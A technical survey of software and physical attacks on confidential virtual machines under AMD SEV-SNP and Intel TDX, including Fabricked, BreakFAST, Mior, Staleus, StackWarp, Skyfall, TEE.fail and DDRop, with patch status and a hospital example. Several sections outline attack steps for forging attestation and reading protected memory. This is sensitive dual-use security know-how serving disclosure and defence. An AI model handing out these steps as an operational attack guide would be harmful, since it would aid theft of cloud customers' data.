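Software that controls a CVM can obtain session keys and get data back from the GPU in normal operation. Gu and colleagues provide evidence of this, although they did not set out to attack a CVM. In their own CVM, they matched the session keys that CUDA used to those the driver had derived, and they logged the driver as it read data back from device memory.

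No one has yet tested whether an attacker who breaks into someone else's CVM can do the same. An attacker who takes full control should be able to, because they could use the functions that the hospital's software already uses. An attacker who can only read memory is less certain to succeed, because they would have to find the right keys among many gigabytes of data and match them to the recorded messages before the CVM restarts.

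## Software attacks by a hostile hypervisor on confidential virtual machines

Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published eight attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that need no physical access to the server. Five of them corrupt the records that the processor relies on to protect a CVM, giving someone who controls the host full access to the CVM's memory. Of the other three, StackWarp disrupts programs inside the CVM, Skyfall leaks data from inside the processor, and an attack on AMD's older EPYC Milan chips steals the secret behind their attestation reports. Researchers have published much less about software attacks on Intel's TDX.

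### The ownership table and the security co-processor

AMD's original SEV encrypted a virtual machine's memory. SEV-ES also protected its registers, the small stores inside the CPU that hold the values it is working on. SEV-SNP, which first appeared in the EPYC Milan processors, added protection against changes to memory. Milan uses the Zen 3 core design, and the next two EPYC generations use Zen 4 and Zen 5.

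The memory controller encrypts a CVM's memory in blocks of 16 bytes. The ciphertext depends on the CVM's key and the block's location, so the same plaintext at the same location always produces the same ciphertext, as Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde explain in *BREAKFAST*. A hypervisor could therefore save a page of ciphertext and put it back later, and the CVM would read old data that decrypts correctly. It could also swap two of the CVM's pages by editing the address tables it keeps for the CVM.

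SEV-SNP's Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records the owner of each page, is meant to prevent both. Each entry covers 4 kilobytes of main memory and also records the address at which the owner uses the page. The CPU checks the table on every memory access. The IOMMU makes a similar check for devices and blocks any DMA to memory that does not belong to the hypervisor.

The RMP is stored in main memory, so it has entries for its own pages. Once SEV-SNP is running, these entries stop the hypervisor from editing the table.

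A small co-processor on the same chip, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), sets up the RMP. It runs firmware signed by AMD, starts before the main CPU cores, gives the memory controller each CVM's key, and signs attestation reports. For each CVM, it also keeps a "guest context page" in main memory. Two items on this page matter to an attacker:

- The launch measurement is the 48-byte hash of the CVM's starting software that the PSP copies into the attestation report.
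- The debugging bit records whether the CVM's owner allows debugging. If the bit is on, the hypervisor can ask the PSP to decrypt any page of the CVM or to write to it.

Developers use the debugging feature for testing. The hospital would leave it off, and it could check the setting in the attestation report.

The PSP encrypts the guest context page with a key that changes each time the host starts. But Schlüter, Wech and Shinde report in *FABRICKED* that nothing checks the ciphertext for changes. Only the RMP stops the hypervisor from overwriting the page. An attacker who gets past the RMP can therefore turn on debugging and have the PSP decrypt the CVM's memory, without learning the CVM's key.

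### RMPocalypse: one write during set-up

The RMP cannot protect itself until its own entries are in place. AMD therefore has the PSP fill in the table while other protections keep the main CPU cores away from it. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) reports that these protections were incomplete and left a short period in which the main cores could still write to the table.

*RMPocalypse* showed that a single 8-byte write was enough to compromise the entire RMP. According to the project's website, the exploit lets an attacker read and write a CVM's memory, turn on debugging, forge launch measurements and restore old register contents. It affects Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors.

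AMD released fixes in October 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* lists the flaw as CVE-2025-0033, with a severity of 6.0 out of 10. That score is moderate, although the flaw defeats the main purpose of SEV-SNP. Severity scores usually drop when an attack requires high privileges, but a CVM is supposed to withstand attackers who have them.

### Fabricked: writes that never arrive

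Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found another way to interfere with the set-up. AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips and connects them with a network called Infinity Fabric. The network uses the address in each request to route it to either main memory or a device, such as a USB controller, with separate routing rules for each.

The PSP sets the rules for main memory and locks them before the main cores start. The BIOS, the start-up firmware on the motherboard (also called UEFI), sets the rules for devices. AMD lets the motherboard maker write this code because the maker knows which devices are on the board. SEV-SNP's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is meant to withstand an attacker who replaces it.

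The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker installs a modified BIOS that never asks the PSP to lock the device rules. The host otherwise starts normally.
2. The hypervisor fills the memory reserved for the RMP with entries of its own choice, including entries that allow it to edit the table later.
3. The hypervisor changes a device rule so that it covers the addresses of the RMP, then asks the PSP to start SEV-SNP.
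4. The PSP writes the secure starting values. Infinity Fabric follows the device rule and sends them to an address where no device responds, so they disappear.
5. The PSP reports success. The hypervisor restores the original rule, and SEV-SNP runs with the attacker's table.

The fourth step depends on a second flaw. Infinity Fabric ignores the device rules when the main cores request main memory, but gives those rules priority when the PSP requests it. The researchers first stored a test value in main memory, pointed a device rule at its address, and found that the main cores could still read the value. They then pointed the rule at the RMP and had a network card access memory. The IOMMU blocked the card because its lookups in the RMP returned the standard reply for a missing device. The researchers then used the same method to divert the PSP's writes.

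The PSP's published source code marks these requests as meant for main memory. Schlüter and colleagues could not determine whether the hardware ignores this mark or loses it on the way.

### From a broken table to readable memory

With control of the RMP, the hypervisor can write to the guest context page, but the page is still encrypted, so it cannot directly turn on the debugging bit. However, changing any part of an encrypted 16-byte block makes the whole block decrypt to random values, so the bit has a 50% chance of being on. The hypervisor changes the block containing the bit, tries a debugging command, and repeats this until the PSP accepts one.

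Schlüter and colleagues ran this attack 1,006 times. Each run took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, and the CVM could not detect the failed attempts. The hypervisor could then read and write all of the CVM's memory. In the hospital's case, that memory would include the prompts and any GPU session keys held there. The hospital would have checked the debugging setting at start-up, when debugging was still off.

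Forging the launch measurement does not depend on chance, and it worked every time. The host starts an unmodified copy of the hospital's software and saves the encrypted measurement from its guest context page. It then starts an altered copy and, just before that copy requests its attestation report, overwrites its measurement with the saved one. The PSP then signs a report containing the hash the hospital expects.

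The researchers tested Fabricked only on an EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 processor, because they had no suitable motherboards for older generations. They avoided testing it in a commercial cloud, where providers restrict firmware changes and a mistake could have disabled the server. AMD acknowledged the flaw in August 2025 and assigned it CVE-2025-54510. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD's April 2026 bulletin lists patches for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, which suggests that all three were vulnerable.

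Some servers have a separate chip that lets only the motherboard maker's signed firmware start. The chip could stop an intruder who has gained root on the host, but not necessarily a dishonest cloud provider, because large providers often design their own motherboards. SEV-SNP does not check whether such a chip is present. Fabricked is therefore a more realistic attack for a cloud provider than for an intruder.

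### Mior: a graphics card in place of main memory

In Fabricked, the PSP's writes disappear, so the PSP would notice if it read the values back. Mior, which the ETH Zurich researchers made public in November 2026, avoids this by sending the writes to a device that can store the values and return them correctly. The researchers used the memory of a graphics card they controlled. They believe the PSP does read the values back, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

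The PSP's checks then pass, although part of the real RMP in main memory remains uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table from the hypervisor. The rest of the attack is much like Fabricked. The hypervisor edits the RMP, turns on debugging in a CVM whose owner had disabled it, and uses the PSP's commands to read and write the CVM's memory.

This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, the researchers copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one. The malicious machine's attestation reports then described the harmless software.

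Mior has more requirements than most of the other attacks. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS and have a PCIe device such as a graphics card. The attacker uses the card to carry out the attack, and the researchers did not read data from a victim's GPU. Because Mior corrupts the table during set-up, an attacker who gains control of a host while the hospital's CVM is running would also have to restart SEV-SNP, which would interrupt the CVM. The same applies to Fabricked and RMPocalypse.

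AMD's optional ciphertext hiding feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a CVM's memory. Mior's debugging and attestation tests both worked with this feature on, as expected, because the PSP decrypts the data for the attacker.

The researchers ran Mior on one EPYC 9135. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips potentially vulnerable but could not change the BIOS on a machine that used them. They describe Mior as a flaw separate from Fabricked, and it also worked on firmware from before the Fabricked fix. AMD lists corrected SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware in December, so many servers probably still lack it.

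### BreakFAST: switching off the check on devices

BreakFAST turns off the IOMMU's check of the RMP, so that devices can reach a CVM's private memory. It leaves the RMP itself intact and does not need a modified BIOS.

The setting that controls this check is on an internal network through which the processor's components receive their configuration. AMD ranks access to this network from level 0, the most privileged, to level 7. The PSP has level 0 access. The hypervisor runs on the main cores, which have level 7 access, so it cannot change the setting directly.

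Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde tricked the PSP into writing to an internal component. This is a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker gets a privileged component to misuse its privileges. The hypervisor first starts a dummy CVM with debugging allowed. It then moves the internal component's address range to overlap with one of the dummy's pages, and asks the PSP to write to that page. The request passes the PSP's checks because the address appears to belong to main memory, but the processor delivers the write to the component, with the PSP's level 0 privileges.

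AMD has published almost nothing about the six candidate components, so the researchers did not know which would be useful. They settled on one named FASTREG. They changed its control value, compared what they could read, and found that FASTREG is a movable 1 MB window onto the 4 GB configuration network. Using the PSP, they moved the window to the IOMMU's settings and switched off the check.

The researchers then used a GeForce RTX 3080 graphics card in the host to write to protected memory by DMA, though any device capable of DMA would work. Data read by the card is still encrypted, so they used the card to alter the victim's guest context page until the debugging bit was set. They paused the CVM during the attack and restored the original page afterwards, which left almost nothing for the hospital to notice.

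| Step | Average time | Longest time | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off the IOMMU's check, once each time the host starts | 133 ms | 137.8 ms | 1,024 |
| Turning on debugging | 3.2 ms | 25 ms | 100,000 |
| Replacing the launch measurement | 1.1 ms | 2.1 ms | 100,000 |

Every attempt to turn on debugging eventually succeeded, and about half needed only one try, which took 1.3 milliseconds. The complete attack worked on a Zen 4 EPYC 9124 and a Zen 5 EPYC 9135.

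BreakFAST is a greater concern than Mior if the attacker is an outsider. An intruder who escaped from a neighbouring virtual machine and took over the hypervisor could use BreakFAST without replacing the BIOS or restarting the host. The attack requires a DMA device, and a GPU server has several.

Giersfeld and colleagues reported the attack to AMD in September 2025. AMD acknowledged it and assigned CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972. It is unclear whether fixes have reached servers. The researchers suggest locking the internal components' addresses early in start-up and having the PSP refuse to use those addresses as main memory. They also suggest that the PSP handle routine hypervisor requests with lower privileges, though this may require new hardware.

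### Staleus: two versions of the same memory

CPU cores keep copies of recently used data in caches, so a cache can hold a newer value than main memory does. Normally, when another component requests the data, the hardware checks the caches and supplies the newest version. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) found that a hypervisor could turn off this check for requests from the PSP.

The PSP then reads only from main memory, so if the main cores have changed a value in their cache, the PSP gets the old one. If the PSP writes a new value, the cores can later overwrite it by copying their cached version back to main memory. Schlüter and Shinde used this inconsistency to forge a guest context page and turn on debugging in a CVM that had passed attestation. They also inserted their own code into the CVM and biased Linux's random number generator, which could make encryption keys easier to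 guess.

AMD had not documented the relevant setting for its CPUs. The researchers found a clue in the Linux kernel driver for AMD's 2017 Vega graphics chips, which use the same kind of internal network.

Staleus belongs to a family that researchers call interconnect corruption attacks (XCA), which also includes Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) reports that the attack needs only control of the hypervisor and succeeded every time on the same two processor models as BreakFAST. AMD issued an advisory and assigned CVE-2025-54509, but the dates of any patches are unclear.

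The four attacks have different causes, so fixing one does not fix the others. But they share a design weakness, which is that the PSP relies on an internal network that the hypervisor or the BIOS can partly reconfigure. AMD may have to keep issuing separate patches until it locks those settings or makes the PSP independent of them.

### StackWarp: a hidden switch shared by two threads

Many CPU cores can run two programs at once, a feature called simultaneous multithreading (SMT) or hyperthreading. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hypervisor running on one half of a core could disrupt a CVM running on the other half.

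A program keeps temporary values and the locations it must return to in an area of memory called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer marks the current position in it. AMD's cores have a circuit that speeds up changes to this pointer, and an undocumented switch turns the circuit on or off for both halves of the core. The two halves do not synchronise correctly when the switch changes, so an attacker can shift the CVM's stack pointer by a predictable amount. A program in the CVM then reads the wrong value or returns to the wrong place.

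The researchers used this against CVMs in four ways. They recovered a private encryption key, logged in through OpenSSH without the password, gained root through the administrator tool sudo, and gained root by running code in the CVM's kernel. A single faulty signature was enough to reveal a 2,048-bit RSA key, according to The Hacker News (2026). An attacker with root in the hospital's CVM could operate the CVM's GPUs as the hospital does.

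The switch exists on Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors, although SEV-SNP requires at least Zen 3. AMD released updates to its microcode, the low-level code inside the CPU, in July and October 2025. It planned to release platform firmware for some embedded processors in April 2026. Operators can also block the attack by turning off SMT, which reduces performance. The hospital can check remotely that SMT is off because SEV-SNP's attestation report includes the CVM's multithreading policy.

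### Skyfall: data left in the cache

Skyfall reads leftover data inside the processor but cannot change a CVM. It builds on Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of AMD flaws from 2025 in which the timing of instructions reveals data.

An AMD core finds data in its cache quickly by computing a short tag from the address and using it to guess where the data is. Different addresses can have the same tag. *SKYFALL* explains that the processor also computes tags for data that ordinary software cannot access. An attacker can use one of their own addresses with a matching tag to make the processor briefly work with the protected data before it detects the mistake. The attacker can then infer the data from the timing of later instructions.

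The hypervisor deliberately makes a confidential virtual machine (CVM) fail to start so that the CVM's data ends up in the cache. By the time the start fails, the processor has already cached part of the CVM's saved registers, and it skips its usual cleanup. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google used this attack to recover register contents and a disk-encryption key from a test CVM.

The test with the key was easier than a real attack would be, because the researchers changed the CVM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. According to The Hacker News, they think a real attacker could use an existing tool, SEV-Step, to run the CVM one instruction at a time until the key appeared. The same approach might expose a GPU session key while the driver is encrypting a prompt, but the researchers did not report testing this.

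Skyfall, demonstrated on EPYC processors, needs only control of the hypervisor. AMD assigned it CVE-2026-40671. AMD lists corrected microcode dated 12 August 2026 and planned to deliver platform firmware to server makers in November.

### Patches and who installs them

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Processors | Status of AMD's fix in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Released in October 2025 |
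| StackWarp | Hypervisor, SMT on | Zen 1 to 5 | Microcode released in July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Shown on Zen 5; patches cover Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Announced in April 2026 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor and a DMA device | Shown on Zen 4 and 5 | Unclear |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Shown on Zen 4 and 5 | Advisory issued, patch dates unclear |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a PCIe device | Shown on Zen 5; Zen 3 and 4 possibly affected | SEV firmware dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for December |
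| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Shown on EPYC processors | Microcode dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for November |

AMD usually sends platform firmware to server makers, who adapt it and pass it to operators. EPYC processors can also load some SEV firmware and microcode updates without a restart, but AMD tells customers to get the BIOS updates for Mior and Skyfall from their server maker.

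This arrangement is awkward for confidential computing because the company that installs the patch may be the attacker. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers must learn about a flaw before their customers do, so that they can fix it before it becomes public. A dishonest provider could use that time to attack its customers, or could choose not to install the patch.

The hospital can defend itself by checking the firmware and microcode versions in the attestation report and refusing to send data to an outdated host. Fabricked, Mior and BreakFAST report forging the launch measurement, but they do not report forging these versions. The check should therefore remain useful against a provider that has not patched its hosts, as long as nobody can sign a report with a false version.

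### The secret behind Milan's attestation

AMD designed its signing keys to prevent firmware from reporting a false version. Each processor contains a secret root seed. When the PSP starts, it hashes the seed repeatedly and gives the firmware only the result, from which the signing key is derived. The number of passes is 255 minus the firmware's security version, which ranges from 0 to 255. Firmware at version 10 therefore gets the seed after 245 passes, and firmware at version 11 gets it after 244.

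A hash function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Version 11 can compute version 10's key with one more pass of the hash, but version 10 cannot compute version 11's. So if an attacker installs version 10 because it has a known flaw, that version's reports should still identify it as version 10.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Muyan Shen and Yu Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences show how to get around this on EPYC Milan by stealing the root seed itself. They assume that the attacker has root on the host and can replace the motherboard firmware, for example through the baseboard management controller. They tested the attack on EPYC 7413 processors.

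The first of the attack's two parts, MilanLaunchy, exploits a flaw in how the PSP decrypts its firmware. AMD disclosed the flaw in 2021 as CVE-2021-26315 but gave no technical details, and nobody had publicly shown that it was exploitable. Shen and Qin worked out the details by analysing the firmware, then used the flaw to run their own code on the PSP.

The second part, BadFuse, targets the fuses, one-time switches on the chip that store permanent secrets. AMD had blocked software from reading the sensitive fuses but had not properly blocked it from writing to them. Shen and Qin found two ways to use this flaw to obtain the complete root seed. They could burn their own public key into the chip, which then accepted their firmware with a higher security version, or recover the seed one bit at a time through a side channel.

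An attacker who has the seed can sign reports that list any firmware version for that processor. For example, a cloud company could run old firmware that is still vulnerable to Fabricked and send the hospital a report that lists the latest version. The attacker needs to extract the seed only once per processor.

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD in January 2026, and AMD published a security brief after the embargo ended on 12 May. They reported BadFuse in April. AMD responded, but it is unclear whether the company can fully fix Milan, because the PSP's first start-up code is permanent and a firmware update cannot make a stolen seed secret again. The hospital could avoid the problem by accepting reports only from newer processors, since the researchers demonstrated the theft only on Milan.

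### Intel TDX

Intel has no direct equivalent of the PSP. Instead, signed Intel code running on the main CPU cores checks that the BIOS has configured the machine correctly before TDX starts. According to XCA, Staleus depends on a co-processor like AMD's and so does not apply to TDX. Nobody has established whether attacks similar to Fabricked or BreakFAST could work on Intel hardware.

*HECKLER* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated a software attack on both TDX and SEV-SNP that uses interrupts, the signals that make a CPU stop its current task and deal with an event. A hypervisor normally delivers interrupts to its virtual machines, for example when a network packet arrives, but a hostile hypervisor can send false ones at chosen moments. The CVM's kernel responds by running code that changes a program's state, and the attacker can use the change to break the CVM's confidentiality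 and integrity. The attack does not break the memory encryption, so a CVM's kernel can in principle defend itself by rejecting unexpected interrupts.

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, also examined whether a malicious BIOS could defeat TDX and found no such weakness, according to Schlüter, Wech and Shinde's paper on Fabricked. That is reassuring because Fabricked and Mior both start with a malicious BIOS. But the reviewers complained that missing specifications and source code made TDX hard to evaluate, and their finding does not rule out flaws in the rest of Intel's TDX software.

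Project Zero's earlier review of SEV-SNP proposed attacking a CVM by turning on its debugging bit after attestation. The attack remained theoretical for years, until researchers found ways to write to the guest context page.

TDX's shorter list of published attacks is weak evidence that it is safer, because the list partly reflects how difficult Intel has made it to look for them. The Fabricked researchers wanted to study Intel's processors as well, but gave up because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. They turned to AMD because it had published manuals, start-up code and some of the PSP's firmware. Intel's hardware may have similar weak points, since *BREAKFAST* mentions earlier work that found an undocumented instruction on several Intel processors with privileged access to their internal networks.

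## Attacks on memory modules, and the forged attestations they allow

A technician with access to the server room can attack a CVM through the server's memory modules. The usual tool is an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The processor encrypts the CVM's data before writing it to the module, so the interposer captures only ciphertext. But on servers, the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and the processor does not check that memory returns the latest value written (a guarantee called freshness). In 2025 and 2026, researchers used repeated ciphertexts to steal an Intel attestation key, and replayed old ciphertexts to turn on debugging in a CVM.

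### Reading a secret from repeated ciphertexts

Intel's TDX encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks with AES-XTS. Like AMD's memory encryption, AES-XTS is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same address again produces the same ciphertext. Confidential GPU mode avoids these repeats by using a counter that changes with every message, but memory encryption has no such counter.

Suppose a program in the hospital's CVM handles a secret number in small pieces, each with a value of 0, 1, 2 or 3, and writes each piece in turn to the same block of memory. The attacker first watches the program handle numbers that the attacker already knows, and notes the ciphertext of each value (shortened here to four characters):

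| Value | Ciphertext |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7F2C |
| 1 | B904 |
| 2 | 13E8 |
| 3 | D65A |

The program then handles the secret number, and the interposer records 13E8, B904, 7F2C and 13E8. The attacker looks these up in the dictionary and gets 2, 1, 0 and 2. These are the secret's digits in base 4, so the attacker can calculate it as 2 × 64 + 1 × 16 + 0 × 4 + 2 = 146 without the encryption key.

A dictionary like this works only if the block can hold few different values. A GPU session key is 32 random bytes and fills two blocks, each with about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, which is too many to list. Prompts are also hard to read this way, because a block holds four 4-byte tokens and a 128,000-token vocabulary allows about 2.7 × 10^20 combinations. The attacker could at most recognise a phrase that had appeared at the same address before.

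### Old data that still decrypts

Suppose a doctor corrects a patient's dose from 50 mg to 5 mg, and the CVM writes the new value to memory. If an attacker stops this write from reaching the memory module, the module still holds the old ciphertext. The processor later reads and decrypts this ciphertext correctly and gets 50 mg, without detecting that the value is out of date.

Intel's older TEE technology, SGX, protects part of a program, called an enclave. On PCs, it used stronger memory encryption that resisted both problems, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel moved to deterministic encryption on servers to raise the limit to 1 TB. The hospital's 140 GB model alone is more than 250 times the old limit. Checking freshness at that scale adds a lot of overhead because the processor needs a version number for every block and has to protect those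 numbers from the attacker too.

### From DDR4 to DDR5

Three attacks led up to the current ones. BadRAM, from 2024, made a memory module report a false size, so that two addresses led to the same memory cells and an attacker could reach protected memory through the address that the processor did not guard. Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks for such duplicates when the machine starts. Battering RAM, from 2025, got past this check with an interposer that behaves normally at start-up and redirects addresses later. According to Keysight (2025), the interposer cost less than $50 and allowed researchers to read and change the memory of SGX enclaves and to falsify attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP. WireTap, published at about the same time, only recorded the memory traffic. It cost about $1,000 and took less than 45 minutes to extract a key that could sign false SGX reports, according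 to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The researchers used such a report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data private, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on DDR4 memory, which Intel's Xeon servers used through the third generation. Newer servers use DDR5, which runs faster and has a different command format.

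### TEE.fail: stealing Intel's attestation key

TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik, extended WireTap's method to DDR5 memory. The researchers built their attack device for less than $1,000 from secondhand equipment, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at about $170,000.

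The attack on an Intel server works as follows:

1. The attacker places the interposer between a memory module and its slot, and connects it to a logic analyser, an instrument that records electrical signals.
2. TDX requires at least eight memory modules, which together have 16 channels, but the analyser can record only one. The attacker therefore changes the host's kernel so that it puts the victim's important memory pages on that channel.
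3. The interposer cannot see data in the processor's caches. The attacker forces this data out to memory and controls the victim's progress closely enough to start each recording at the right moment.
4. The attacker records Intel's own attestation software as it signs a report, and uses a dictionary of ciphertexts to recover its private key.

The attacker needs control of the host's kernel as well as physical access, because the second and third steps require it. A cloud company's technician may have both. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

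The last step resembles the dictionary with four values. To sign a message, the software picks a one-time secret number, *k*, and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. It processes *k* in groups of a few bits, and for each group it picks one entry from a precomputed table. With groups of four bits, for example, the table would have 16 entries. The attacker learns the entries' ciphertexts when the software fills the table, then recognises which entry the software picks for each group, and so recovers *k*.

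The private key follows from *k* by simple arithmetic. The software computes part of the signature, *s*, from the message's hash *h*, another part of the signature *r*, and the private key *d*:

*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

The calculation uses remainders after division by a fixed public number, but the equation can be rearranged as usual:

*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*

Everything on the right except *k* is public. Recording a single signature was enough for the researchers to extract the key.

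The stolen key is a Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel certifies for each machine. It normally certifies a second key, which signs the attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues used it to certify a signing key of their own. They could then sign a TDX or SGX report with any contents, on any computer, and it would pass as genuine.

The extracted key came from a machine with Intel's best security status, "UpToDate", so installing every available update had not protected it. Checking firmware versions would not help the hospital either, because the attacker can write any version into a forged report.

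TEE.fail also worked on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD's ciphertext hiding feature did not prevent the attack, because it stops only the hypervisor from reading ciphertext, and the interposer reads it directly from the memory bus. The attack recovered signing keys from OpenSSL inside a CVM, but the paper does not report extracting the key that signs AMD's own attestation reports.

An attacker can sometimes steal secrets without forging a report. On Secret Network, Chuang and colleagues took a private key directly from an enclave and used it to obtain the master key that protects the whole network's data. A hospital that keeps signing keys in its CVM could lose them in the same way, even if Intel secured its attestation software.

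### A GPU report from another computer

The researchers then used their forged TDX reports against two applications built on dstack: the language-model chat interface and a tool that hosts programming notebooks. Both ran without any TEE but passed NVIDIA's attestation with a GPU report borrowed from another computer.

The nonce in a GPU's report does not prevent this. It shows that a GPU signed the report after the user asked for it, but an attacker can forward the nonce to a genuine GPU elsewhere and return the answer. If the hospital connected to such a server, its checks would give these results:

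| What the hospital checks | What it finds | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| CPU report | Valid signature and expected hash | The attacker wrote the report and signed it with a stolen key |
| GPU report | Valid signature, fresh nonce, confidential mode on | The report describes a GPU in another computer |
| Server that receives the prompts | Appears to be a CVM with a confidential GPU | It is an ordinary machine that the attacker can read |

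The hospital would then send patients' notes to an exposed GPU. But the attacker still cannot read the memory of the genuine GPU, which only signs a report.

The researchers claimed somewhat more than this on their website, writing that stolen attestation keys can "compromise Nvidia's GPU Confidential Computing", according to The Hacker News (2025). They defeated the checks that show a user whether the protection is present, but they did not break the protection itself.

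The deception works only if the hospital also connects to the attacker's server. A dishonest cloud provider can easily arrange this because it decides which machine the hospital gets. An outsider with a stolen key would have to redirect the hospital's connection.

### DDRop: making writes disappear

TEE.fail only observed memory traffic, and had to slow the memory down so that its old analyser could keep up. DDRop, published in September 2026 by researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, changes what the memory contains. Its interposer is a small board of switches that runs at full DDR5 speed. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the parts at $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding assembly and research costs. An attacker can install the interposer in minutes and then run the rest of the attack from software.

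Battering RAM's method of redirecting addresses is impractical on DDR5. DDRop instead makes a write command look faulty, so the memory module discards it. The module would normally report the error, but the interposer blocks the report. The processor continues as if the write had succeeded, and the old value stays in memory.

The researchers used this to break TDX's control over address tables. The host cannot edit a CVM's tables, because Intel's TDX module, the signed software that manages CVMs, keeps them encrypted and makes all the changes. The attack has four steps:

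1. The attacker starts a CVM of their own on the host and leaves carefully chosen data in a page of memory, encrypted with that CVM's key.
2. The host offers the page to the TDX module as a new address table for the attacker's CVM. The TDX module tries to clear the page by writing empty entries.
3. The interposer drops these writes. The old data stays in place and decrypts to table entries that the attacker chose.
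4. The attacker's CVM can now reach any location in main memory, including other CVMs' private pages and the records that TDX keeps about them.

These steps worked every time. The attacker's CVM lacks the other CVMs' keys, so it cannot decrypt their data. But it can overwrite the encrypted record of whether the host may debug the hospital's CVM. As with Fabricked on AMD processors, the overwritten record decrypts to random values, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning on debugging. The host can then use TDX's debugging commands to read the CVM's memory in plaintext. Afterwards, the attacker restores the original ciphertext, and the hospital's attestation looks the same as before.

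The attacker can also forge an attestation report without stealing a signing key. They start a CVM containing, for example, a copy of the hospital's software and a hidden program that leaks every prompt. TDX encrypts its record of this CVM with the CVM's own key, so the attacker can precisely replace the launch measurement in it with the one the hospital expects. The TDX module then issues a valid report with the false measurement.

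### What TDX's stronger mode prevents

TDX has two ways to detect changes to memory. The default, logical integrity, marks which memory belongs to CVMs. The optional cryptographic integrity mode also uses the CVM's key to compute a short authentication code for each block of memory, and stores the code with the block. If an attacker overwrites the hospital's data using another CVM's key, the code no longer matches.

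| Result of DDRop on TDX | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on debugging in another customer's CVM and read its memory | Yes | No |
| Forge the launch measurement of the attacker's own CVM | Yes | Yes |

The stronger mode cannot detect that data is old, because an old block still has the correct code from when the CVM wrote it. The attacker can therefore still reuse old data within their own CVM, which is enough to forge its measurement. The hospital should still prefer a host with cryptographic integrity, because that mode protects a CVM that is already running. According to Intel (2025), the mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores.

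DDRop also works against AMD's SEV-SNP, where it can make a CVM continue with old data, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). De Meulemeester and colleagues report the debugging attack and the forged measurement for TDX, so their evidence of a complete break is stronger for TDX than for SEV-SNP.

DDRop threatens GPU workloads more directly than TEE.fail does because it can expose a real CVM in use. With debugging on, the host can read and change the CVM's memory, which should let it get the prompts and, through the CVM's driver, the weights on the GPU. The researchers did not test DDRop on a CVM with a GPU.

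| Attack | Memory | Cost of the device | How it interferes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Listens | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects addresses | Access to SGX enclaves, false SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Listens | Intel attestation key for TDX and SGX, signing keys in an SEV-SNP CVM |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Drops writes | Access to TDX CVMs, false TDX measurements, old data in SEV-SNP CVMs |

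### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD do not regard these interposer attacks as flaws in their products. Intel did not assign a CVE number to WireTap or Battering RAM because it had stated in 2021 that, when an attacker has physical access, AES-XTS gives limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) extends this position to DDR5 and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope.

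AMD has nevertheless released fixes for some attacks on memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* attributes this to the ease of some of these attacks, which need little physical access or can even run from software, as BadRAM can on certain modules. The deterministic encryption will be much harder to replace. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption circuits, so existing processors will keep the weakness.

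De Meulemeester and colleagues answer that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can enter the building. A technician or contractor could install the interposer in one short visit. Someone could also plant it while the server is in transit, or a government could compel the provider to give access. Chuang and colleagues add that some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine at home, so the TEE is meant to keep out the owner of the hardware.

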